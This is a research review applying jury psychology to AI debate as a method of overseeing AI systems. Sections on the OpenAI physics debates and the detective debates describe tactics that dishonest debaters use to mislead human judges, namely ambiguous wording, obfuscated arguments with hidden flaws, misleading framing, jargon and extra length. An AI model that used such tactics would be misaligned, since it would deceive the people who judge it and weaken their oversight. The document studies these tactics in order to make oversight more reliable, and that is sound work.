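An experimenter could adapt Pennington and Hastie's design to debates about several hidden stories with known answers. Each debater's statements would keep the same wording but appear either in the order of events or in the order in which witnesses or documents supplied them. Varying this order separately for the honest and dishonest sides would give four conditions, as in the mock trial. Each side would speak first in half of the debates. About 200 judges, each deciding one debate, would give a good chance of detecting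 a 20-point effect of either side's order.

If the first prediction is right, judges will be least accurate when only the dishonest side's statements are in story order. To test the second prediction, the experimenter could have another group of judges read the same debates but rule only on a single claim that both debaters accept as decisive. If the prediction is right, story order should matter less to this group. The experimenter would also need to compare the two groups' accuracy, because judges who rule on a single claim might be less swayed by a story but still make more mistakes for lack of context.

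## Can judges tell sound expertise from impressive presentation?

Judges can often tell sound expertise from impressive presentation when they can check the disputed point themselves. When they can't, mock jurors have relied on an expert's credentials or come to doubt both experts equally. Judges in AI debate have the same problem when one debater points out a flaw in the other's argument, because they still have to recognise that the criticism is right.

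### Credentials and technical language

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between judging a message by its content, which takes effort and some understanding, and judging it by clues about its source, such as the speaker's qualifications. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) suspected that even conscientious jurors turn to such clues when testimony is too technical to follow.

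The researchers showed 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a civil trial in which a man claimed that PCBs, chemicals at his workplace, had caused his cancer. One scientist testified for him and one for the company, and the only question was whether PCBs were to blame. The researchers varied the credentials and language of the plaintiff's expert. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. He gave the same evidence either in ordinary words such as "liver disease" or in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly". The company's expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow.

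| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made the expert more convincing when the testimony used technical language, but made no significant difference when it used plain language. The highly qualified expert was also more convincing in technical language than in plain language, although the evidence was the same.

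The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. Cooper and colleagues report the gap between 91% and 64% as highly significant, but the groups had only 12 and 16 members, and by the usual test for small groups, a gap this size would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The estimates in the last column support their conclusion better. Jurors answered about seven out of ten factual questions correctly whichever version they had seen, so poor memory doesn't explain the result. They apparently remembered the evidence but couldn't tell how strong it was.

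The trial had no cross-examination, so nobody challenged either expert directly, whereas debaters in AI debate can always challenge each other. Credentials also matter less in AI debate, because two copies of the same model have the same ones. But either debater can still use jargon, length or a confident tone to impress the judge.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

American courts rely on opponents in much the same way. In 1993 the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court, and argued that cross-examination and opposing experts would limit the harm from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent three decades testing this assumption and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

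Criticism from an opponent can produce sensitivity, where jurors believe weak science less than strong science, or scepticism, where they believe both less. In the invented example below, two debaters criticise each other's cases, one sound and one flawed, and a judge rates how believable each case is from 0 to 100.

| | Sound case | Flawed case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any criticism | 70 | 70 | 0 |
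| After criticism, sensitive judge | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After criticism, sceptical judge | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A debate judge has to pick a winner, so only the difference between the two cases matters. A sensitive judge picks the sound case, while a sceptical judge believes both cases less than before but still has to guess. If all judges were sceptical in this way, honest and dishonest debaters would each win half the time, and training would give neither a reason to tell the truth. In court, scepticism can change the verdict because one side has the burden of proof.

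In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply. Others read testimony from an opposing expert, who either addressed the first expert's methods or did not. Jurors who read any opposing testimony were more sceptical of both experts and convicted more often. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the opposing expert had discussed its methods.

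### When criticism has helped jurors

Cross-examination seems to help jurors recognise only some kinds of flaw. In the studies Kovera reviews, it helped them notice when a study had no control group, meaning no untreated subjects for comparison, but not when a test failed to measure what it was supposed to or gave inconsistent results. Opposing experts did help in one experiment, in which the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusion.

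Jurors can overlook a flaw in expert evidence even when the expert admits it. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a 2019 experiment in which Chorn and Kovera gave 192 mock jurors a psychologist's testimony about an intelligence test. In one version, the psychologist conceded under cross-examination that the result could be invalid. She had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have influenced the scores. Such cross-examinations did not improve jurors' evaluation of the test. Chorn and Kovera suggest that a missing control group may be easier to recognise than this kind of flaw because ordinary people are more familiar with it.

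Legal experience didn't help much either. Chorn and Kovera also asked 111 trial judges whether they would admit this kind of evidence and 95 attorneys whether they would try to exclude it. The quality of the testing did not affect either group's decisions, though the attorneys rated an unreliable test lower.

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports the jury experiment most like a debate. The researchers adapted the PCB trial for 192 students in six-person juries. Each side's expert described a study of rats, and the two studies reached opposite conclusions. One had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, while the other had none of these. Each side had the better study in half of the trials, so the researchers could count a verdict as accurate if it favored the side with the better study.

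Everyone heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer point out the specific flaws in the weaker study. The table gives the average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Stronger expert | Weaker expert |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws not pointed out, before discussion | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Flaws pointed out, before discussion | 4.5 | 4.5 |
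| Flaws not pointed out, after discussion | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Flaws pointed out, after discussion | 5.1 | 3.5 |

By the end, jurors who had heard about the flaws showed sensitivity, trusting the stronger expert more and the weaker one less. But most of the difference appeared only after they had talked to each other. Before that, the criticism had only lowered their trust in the weaker expert to the level of their trust in the stronger one. Salerno and colleagues also report that hearing about the flaws made individuals more confident in the accurate verdict, but only by an average of about one point on a 22-point scale.

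This task was also easier than judging a debate, because nobody falsely accused the stronger study of bad methods. A dishonest debater can invent flaws in a sound argument, and the judge then has to decide which of two criticisms is correct.

Jurors who recognise the better expert may still not reach the right verdict. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, jury-eligible people rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect these ratings. A debate judge is less likely to make this mistake, because the verdict is itself a choice between the two debaters.

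### What this predicts for debates

Jury research predicts that an opponent's rebuttal will improve a debate judge's accuracy if the judge can check that it is right, perhaps against a quotation or with a simple calculation. Otherwise, even a correct rebuttal should leave the judge doubting both sides or relying on presentation.

An experimenter could test this by giving every judge the same correct rebuttal but only half of them the means to check it. None of the experiments described here did this with human judges. The available evidence comes from comparing debates where judges could check the disputed claims with debates where they could not.

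### The physics debates at OpenAI

In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI held debates between people about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The debaters understood the physics, which the judges found confusing. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

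Early debates, in which debaters could write what they liked, did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. If they spoke first, they could frame the puzzle misleadingly and then make true statements within that frame, which left the honest debater attacking someone else's explanation.

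The team then made debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, much as Irving and colleagues had proposed. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. Suppose one claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The argument has two parts:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5).
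- There are two primes between 5 and 10 (5 and 7).

Both statements are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the total counts 5 twice. If the honest debater objects to the double counting, the dishonest one can reply that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5. If the honest debater then points out that this leaves only one prime in the second group, the dishonest one can say that the range includes 5 after all.

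In the physics debates, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, and the honest debater had only a few hundred characters to distinguish them. As predicted, the honest debater had a correct objection but often couldn't make the judge see it.

The researchers responded with a form of cross-examination, in which a debater could question a separate copy of the opponent that could not coordinate its answer with the original. With human debaters they approximated this, for example by using teams of two. A dishonest debater then had to settle on one meaning or risk contradicting the copy, and this seemed to help.

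A harder problem to fix was that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Buhl and colleagues call such arguments obfuscated. For example, suppose a standard test proves that a very large number has prime factors, but nobody can find them. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below a certain value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which.

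Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But as far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could build less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments can be long too, so the dishonest debater can also complain that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest argument, and the judge then hears much the same objection from both sides.

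Even a perfectly sensitive judge therefore could not solve the problem of hidden flaws, because the honest debater has no specific rebuttal for the judge to recognise as right.

The physics debates show that these strategies can work, but not how often they would. The team was looking for ways to make debate fail, and changed the rules whenever it found one. It also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws.

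### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive helped the honest side in hidden-text debates. They had a language model write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which could not see the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge, regardless of whether it was correct.

Twenty debaters competed in a tournament before an AI judge and were rated as chess players are. On this scale, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Each debater received separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters generally did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other, the AI judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

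Selecting for persuasiveness helped the AI judge when there was an opponent. When a consultant argued alone, the same kind of selection made the judge less accurate, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones.

These comparisons all used AI judges. The human judges saw only the most persuasive debaters, so Khan and colleagues did not test whether increasing persuasiveness also makes people more accurate. The human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The researchers also chose them more carefully than courts choose jurors, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

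These judges don't seem to have become sceptical of both sides. They were somewhat underconfident, but they tended to be more confident when they were right. After debates without questions, they were at least 75% sure in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They write that without it, a dishonest debater could "simply create an alternative narrative" and the judge would have no way to discover this. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

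*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) later tested AI judges and found a smaller benefit, with stronger debaters making judges only slightly more accurate. The improvement appeared in tasks where debaters could quote from a text and was less evident in tasks without one. This fits the prediction, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

### Rhetoric in the detective debates

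The judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates had no verified quotations to rely on. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices: technical language, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which uses early information to influence how people judge what follows. Overall, the devices increased that side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would win about 59%.

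The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for length. Only a fraction of the judges saw each device, so none of the estimates was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment can't show which devices work. The result for length is also hard to attribute to presentation, since the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason.

Liu and colleagues also selected debates in which the devices influenced AI judges. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Rhetoric that has not passed this test might affect people less, but a debater trained against human judges could discover devices that work better on them.

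The amount of checkable evidence may also affect how much rhetoric matters. In the New York debates, where quotations were verified, rhetoric and style rarely caused mistakes. But the researchers did not vary the rhetoric, so the two results are not directly comparable.

After giving their verdicts, the detective judges said whether they had noticed any bias and which side had shown it. About 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Perhaps they noticed the manipulation and discounted the argument. But people who have just voted against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased, which would produce the same pattern even if they had noticed nothing while reading.

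Discounting the manipulated side would not necessarily make a judge more accurate, either. That side was right half the time, so a judge who ruled against every debater who used jargon would reject some correct answers.

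## What does discussion do to a jury's verdict?

Discussion seldom changes which side wins. In about nine trials out of ten, the jury returns the verdict that most of its members favoured when they first voted. Discussion has more effect on how far jurors move in that direction and how sure they feel. It can also help them use the evidence. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, it helped jurors recognise the sounder study.

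### The first ballot

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led part of the Chicago Jury Project, interviewed jurors from 225 real trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first vote. They reported in a 1966 book that the majority's choice became the verdict more than 90% of the time. Devine and colleagues found the same pattern in later studies of real and mock juries.

They also pooled the results of more than 20 studies according to how the jurors had split before deliberating. The table shows what happened in six-person juries, most of them mock juries in criminal cases.

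| Initial split (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 52 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 97 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Of the 1,066 juries that began with a majority and at least one dissenter, 70% ended with the majority's verdict, 8% with the minority's, and 21% without agreement. Mock juries fail to agree much more often than real ones. Among the juries that reached a verdict, the majority won 89% of the time, close to Kalven and Zeisel's figure.

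The exceptions mostly favour the defendant. Of the 90 juries in which the minority won, 77 acquitted, and evenly split juries acquitted more than three times as often as they convicted. In a 1988 analysis of 12 studies, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that a two-thirds majority won 94% of the time when it favoured acquittal and 67% of the time when it favoured conviction. They argue that criminal law's requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt gives jurors who favour acquittal an advantage in the discussion.

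This pull towards acquittal may be weaker outside the laboratory. Half of the 10 evenly split juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study convicted, as did 71% of the 24 in a later study of real trials. Debate judges have no presumption of innocence to apply, so an evenly split group of them should show no such pull.

The success of majorities doesn't prove that they pressure minorities. All the jurors have heard the same trial, so whatever persuaded four of them may eventually persuade the other two. Some juries also talk before they first vote, so their first ballot already reflects some discussion.

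An experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1995), described by Devine and colleagues, suggests that who outnumbers whom during discussion can affect the verdict even when the evidence is the same. Six-person juries, each split four to two, considered a case that could end in a death sentence. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they outnumbered the third member. When these juries came back together, they never chose the death penalty and usually failed to agree. The juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose death. Dissenters apparently hold out longer if they discover early that they have an ally.

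### Group polarization

When jurors can give a rating or a sum of money instead of a simple verdict, discussion often moves them beyond their original average, further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization, although the members move together rather than apart.

In a 1976 study, David Myers and Martin Kaplan had mock jurors discuss traffic cases in which the defendant appeared either guilty or innocent. After discussion, the jurors judged the apparently guilty defendants more harshly than before and the apparently innocent ones more leniently.

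Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, looked for the same effect in punitive damages, money that a civil jury can make a defendant pay as punishment. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each person watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and wrote down a judgment. Each jury then had 30 minutes to agree unanimously on a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and an award in dollars, and 401 juries agreed on both.

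| Cases | Average rating, individuals | Average rating, juries | Typical award, individuals | Typical award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Five with the lowest awards | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

The typical awards are averages of the median award in each case. In one case, about a seaman injured when a container of molten sulphur failed, the median rose from $1.5 million among individuals to $10 million among juries.

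The ratings polarized in both directions, with juries harsher than individuals in serious cases and more lenient in minor ones. Awards in minor cases had little room to fall because many people had already chosen zero, while nothing limits how high an award can go. Schkade and colleagues also suggest a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people find arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

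Averaging could explain part of the increase, because one member who wants a very large award pulls the average well above the median. But more than a fifth of the juries awarded at least as much as their highest member had wanted before discussion, which averaging cannot produce unless all the members started with the same figure.

Discussion didn't make the awards more consistent either. The juries' awards had a standard deviation of about $14 million, compared with under $3 million for the median awards of their members. Schkade and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the juries' higher average award, because larger awards tend to vary more. They found little sign that the discussions themselves were erratic.

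These cases have no correct award, so the study cannot show whether discussion made the decisions better. The punishment ratings are a closer guide to AI debate than the awards, because they have an upper limit, as a debate judge's probability does. The ratings moved by only a few tenths of a point. Exxon funded the research while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though the researchers state that the conclusions are their own.

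### New arguments and social comparison

One explanation of polarization is that discussion gives people new arguments. If most members of a group lean towards guilt, most of the arguments they can contribute will favour guilt, and each member will hear some for the first time. Suppose two jurors start at even odds, and each notices two points for guilt and one for innocence. Each point for guilt doubles the odds of guilt, and each point for innocence halves them. Before they talk, both jurors put the odds at 2 to 1 for guilt. If they noticed different points and share them, they each have four points for guilt and two for innocence, which makes the odds 4 to 1.

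This shift is reasonable because the jurors have learned something. If they had noticed the same points, repeating them should change nothing, though it might still make both jurors feel surer.

The other explanation is social comparison. People learn what the others think and adjust their view to fit in, or to hold the favoured opinion at least as firmly as everyone else. Schkade and colleagues cite an experiment by Myers (1978) in which learning other people's opinions without any discussion had a similar polarizing effect. New arguments can't easily explain that result.

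Experiments on juries support both explanations. Devine and colleagues report that Stasser and others (1984) formed juries with a two-thirds majority and asked two members of that majority to argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors' opinions then followed the number of arguments they heard for each side rather than the number of people who had originally supported it. This suggests that majorities usually win because they make more arguments.

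Experiments on voting order show that the number of jurors on each side also has some influence. In 1988, James Davis and colleagues had six-person juries, split evenly between conviction and acquittal, vote one member at a time. When three guilty votes came first, before any discussion, the fourth juror, who favoured acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as a comparable juror in a simultaneous vote. After five minutes of discussion, this effect disappeared, but jurors who favoured conviction still tended to switch after three votes for acquittal.

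Arguments and the size of each faction may matter at different times. Tanford and Penrod (1986) had juries decide three charges in turn, and found that what jurors said in discussion was most useful for predicting the verdict on the first charge. Devine and colleagues take this to mean that arguments affect early votes, while later votes depend mainly on faction size. Bornstein and Greene are more optimistic about jurors in the minority. They cite evidence that dissenters apparently give in only once careful discussion has convinced them, though the majority may have convinced them of the wrong verdict.

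### Social decision schemes

Groups can also become more extreme than their members through arithmetic alone. In 1973, James Davis proposed describing a group by its social decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each final decision for each initial split among its members. The table of six-person juries above is a decision scheme estimated from data.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, write the model as

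P = πD

where π lists the probabilities of the different initial splits, D is the decision scheme, and P lists the probabilities of the group's possible decisions. If we know how often individuals choose each answer and which scheme the group follows, we can calculate how often the group will choose each answer.

If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A group that always adopts the majority's answer is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for seven people gives 71.0%.

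If each person instead has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority in a group of seven only 29.0%, so adding people makes the group less accurate. The table compares majority rule with three other schemes that Kerr and colleagues discuss.

| Decision scheme | Three people, each 60% right | Seven people, each 60% right | Three people, each 40% right | Seven people, each 40% right |
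|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins | 64.8% | 71.0% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Each side's chance equals its share of members | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Any answer with a supporter is equally likely to win | 57.6% | 51.3% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| The right answer wins if anyone supports it | 93.6% | 99.8% | 78.4% | 97.2% |

Majority rule is the best supported of these schemes for questions with no obvious way to check the answer. The last scheme, "truth wins", describes groups working on problems such as simple mathematics, where one person can show the others why an answer is correct. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin identified the conditions for this. The members must agree on what counts as a correct answer, have enough information to find it, and be able to recognise it when someone proposes it. The person who has the answer must be willing and able to explain it.

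How often a majority is right depends on how jurors' accuracy varies from case to case, as well as on their average accuracy. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time in half of the cases and 40% of the time in the other half, where the evidence misleads most people. The average is 60%, but the majority of a seven-person jury will be right 97% of the time in the first half and 29% in the second. That is about 63% overall, compared with 71% if each juror were right 60% of the time in every case. Taking a majority corrects mistakes that jurors make separately, but it makes errors more likely when the evidence misleads most of them.

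### When groups are more biased than individuals

Kerr and colleagues looked for studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases, 7 of which had only one study each. Groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than they were less biased, but no pattern was consistent. The researchers concluded that neither is more biased in general, and that the result depends on how strong the bias is, how people lean without it, and above all how the group reaches its decision. A larger group usually makes the difference bigger without changing its direction.

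For juries, their analysis gives a fairly definite prediction. If the majority usually wins, discussion should increase the influence of irrelevant information when the evidence is balanced, and reduce it when the evidence strongly favours one side. Suppose hostile newspaper coverage makes each juror 10 percentage points more likely to favour conviction. The table shows the effect on a seven-person jury that always follows its majority.

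| Case | Jurors who favour conviction, without coverage | With coverage | Juries that convict, without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45% | 55% | 39% | 61% |
| Weak prosecution | 5% | 15% | Almost 0% | 1% |

The coverage affects individual jurors equally in both cases. It raises the jury's conviction rate by about 22 points in the balanced case but by only about 1 point in the weak case, where the few jurors it sways are nearly always outvoted.

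An experiment by MacCoun (1990) with only about 60 four-person juries found that discussion amplified bias. The defendant's physical attractiveness changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and by 18 among juries.

Kaplan and Miller (1978) found the opposite. They re-enacted a trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before discussion, mock jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After 10 minutes of discussion in 12-person juries, the difference was no longer clear. Kaplan argued that jurors had talked mostly about the evidence, which reduced the effect of their dislike of the lawyer.

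Kerr and colleagues think the arithmetic is enough to explain this result. Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned the same way and the lawyer's behaviour could sway only a few. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) followed up this explanation by giving mock jurors damaging publicity about the defendant, then either a weak or a moderately strong prosecution case. According to Devine and colleagues' summary, discussion almost eliminated the effect of publicity when the case was weak but increased it when the case was moderately strong. If talking about the evidence were enough to remove the bias, the bias should have shrunk in both conditions.

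A wrong answer can beat a majority that has the right one. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) studied the conjunction error, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They tested people individually and then in groups of four. When three members had avoided the error and one had made it, the group still made it 58% of the time. When only one member had avoided it, the group made it 73% of the time. The wrong answer seemed so natural that its supporters had the advantage in discussion.

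Groups can exaggerate individuals' good habits as well as their bad ones. In the experiment reported in *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments*, participants estimated probabilities from general statistics and information about a particular case. Individuals tended to make the common mistake of neglecting the general statistics, and groups neglected them even more. When the case information came from an inaccurate source, individuals gave it little weight, and groups gave it even less.

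### What discussion improves

The best-supported benefit of jury discussion is better use of the facts. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at reviewing the facts of a case and noticing members' factual errors. This conclusion rests mainly on a book by Hastie and others (1983) and a study by Ellsworth (1989), so the evidence is reasonable but not extensive. Bornstein and Greene report that jurors collectively remember the trial well and rebuke members who bring up irrelevant matters.

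Discussion is much less useful for correcting misunderstandings of the law. A juror who has understood the trial judge's instructions sometimes explains them to the others, but more often the misunderstandings survive. This is probably because jurors can often settle what a witness said by comparing memories, whereas jurors who misunderstand a difficult legal rule may be as confident as those who understand it, and may outnumber them.

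A jury that remembers the evidence better can still discuss it one-sidedly. In *When Juries Fail to Comply with the Law*, Sommer, Horowitz and Bourgeois (2001) studied civil cases in which following the law would have produced an unfair result. Juries that departed from the law drew selectively on evidence that supported the decision they wanted. A group that remembers more may simply have more material to justify its preference.

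Groups also tend to neglect information that only one member has. The lecture notes *Group decision making* describe an experiment in which groups chose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, groups rarely picked the best one, although together they still had all the information. Jurors all hear the same trial, so this problem should affect them less, but if only one juror notices a crucial detail, the jury may never discuss it.

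These benefits have a limited effect on verdicts. If juries end up where their first majority stood nine times out of ten, correcting facts can change the winner from the first vote in at most one case in ten. Many of those reversals seem to come from the pull towards acquittal. Researchers also seldom know the right verdict, so they usually can't tell whether a reversal corrected a mistake. Salerno and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because they knew which study was sounder.

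Discussion also makes people more confident. Kerr and colleagues found that groups are generally more confident than individuals, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are also more overconfident. In research by Sniezek and Henry (1989), cited in *Group decision making*, 98% of participants thought their group's judgments were in the more accurate half. Some of this confidence may be justified, because agreement between people who judged separately is evidence that they are right. Agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence, since the members have influenced one another.

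### If debate judges talked to each other

Jury research predicts that debate judges who discuss their verdict will usually choose the answer most of them favoured beforehand. Discussion should therefore improve on individual accuracy when most judges would be right alone, and reduce it when most would be wrong, for example because a debater's misleading argument persuaded them. The judges should become more confident in both cases.

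The main exception should be debates in which one judge can show the others that an answer is wrong. A judge who notices that a verified quotation contradicts a debater's claim can point this out, and the group may then behave as in the "truth wins" scheme. Without such evidence, a lone judge with the right answer will usually fail to persuade the others.

To test these predictions, researchers would need to record each judge's answer and confidence before the discussion. Finding that groups are more accurate than individuals would not show that discussion helped, because a majority vote without discussion could produce the same improvement.

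## Should several debate judges discuss the case or vote separately?

On the evidence so far, debate judges should vote separately. When Carro and colleagues let people discuss a debate before giving a final answer, they became more confident but no more accurate. The evidence is thin, since few researchers have studied panels of debate judges. UK AISI lists three open questions about using several human raters: whether to give more weight to confident ones, whether to pool their answers, and whether to let them talk first. Carro and colleagues' experiments are relevant to all three.

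### Discussing a debate

In the main discussion experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered alone, and then entered online chat rooms in groups of two to four. A researcher joined each room as a coordinator, posted prepared neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and closed the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. The groups didn't have to agree. Each person then gave a final answer and a confidence rating.

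In a second experiment, 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table also includes results for two voting procedures, which the researchers calculated afterwards from people's individual answers.

| Procedure | Percentages refer to | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 127 individuals | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
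| Discussion with two AI models | 105 individuals | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Discussion among people barely changed the number who were right, which went from 80 to 79. Seven gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. The margin of error on this change is about six percentage points either way, and probably more, because people in the same room influenced each other.

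Their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before the debate to 66 after it, and to 71 after the discussion. The debate also made people more accurate, but accuracy did not improve after the discussion. Some of that last rise in confidence might have happened anyway, since no comparison group answered a third time without a discussion.

The discussions with AI models were more like a second, shorter debate than a jury's deliberation. The researchers assigned one model to each side, limited contributions to 50 words, and didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to. Nine people corrected a wrong answer and six abandoned a right one. That net gain of three could easily be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

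### What voting added

Carro and colleagues made 72 voting groups of three from 216 people who had read a debate and answered alone. The members of each group had read about the same question but never met as a group. A group's answer was the one that at least two members had chosen. Some of these people later took part in discussions, but the votes used the answers they had given beforehand.

The groups' accuracy rose by 19 points, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Of the 216 individuals, 43 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 15 switched the other way, so debate produced a net gain of 28 people, or 13 points. The other six points come from majority voting, which exaggerates a group's leaning, whether towards the right answer or the wrong one.

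If three people judge independently and their individual accuracy rises from 45.4% to 58.4%, their majority's accuracy would rise from 43.1% to 62.5%, which matches the reported results. By this estimate, voting added about four points to accuracy after the debate. It also lowered accuracy before the debate by about two points, because most individual judgments were wrong then. That lower starting point made the gain from debate look larger.

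Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any procedure with several human judges. This doesn't show that voting beats discussion, because they measured the accuracy of groups for voting but of individuals for discussion. Before talking, people in the chat rooms were individually right 63% of the time, so majority votes in independent groups of three would have been right about 69% of the time. A fair comparison would use the majority answer in each room before and after the discussion.

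The voting result of 62.5% is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way for 72 groups. Sorting the same people into different groups of three could have given a different figure, and averaging over many random sortings would have removed this source of random variation.

### Giving confident judges more weight

A majority vote treats a judge who is nearly certain the same as one who is guessing. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe the best way to combine votes when people judge independently and know how likely they are to be right. If a person's chance of being right is *c*, their vote gets the weight

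*w* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

In their example, three students decide whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76% sure the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure of guilt. A simple majority vote would find the suspect guilty. The formula gives the first student's vote a weight of 1.15 and the other two votes 0.04 each, so the group finds the suspect innocent with 75% confidence.

Carro and colleagues used a simpler method, adding up the confidence ratings on each side. A lone judge could then win only by being more confident than the other two combined. A judge with a rating of 90 would lose to two with ratings of 70, but would win under the formula (2.20 against 1.69) if the ratings were true probabilities. So it isn't surprising that weighting made little difference. After the debate, weighted votes gave the right answer in 47 groups and simple majorities in 45, too small a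 difference to show that weighting helped.

The formula would not have worked directly on these ratings, because their scale ran from 0 for "not at all confident" to 100. Someone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right, so a rating of 40 can't be read as a 40% chance of being right. Developers who want to use the formula should ask judges for probabilities and check them against questions with known answers.

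Meyen and colleagues also tested whether groups weigh confidence this way when they talk. In seven groups of three students, each member watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks. The group then had to decide whether the sequences came from a fair coin or from one that favoured red by 60% to 40%. After discussions that usually lasted under two minutes, the groups were about as accurate as the formula and more accurate than a simple majority vote.

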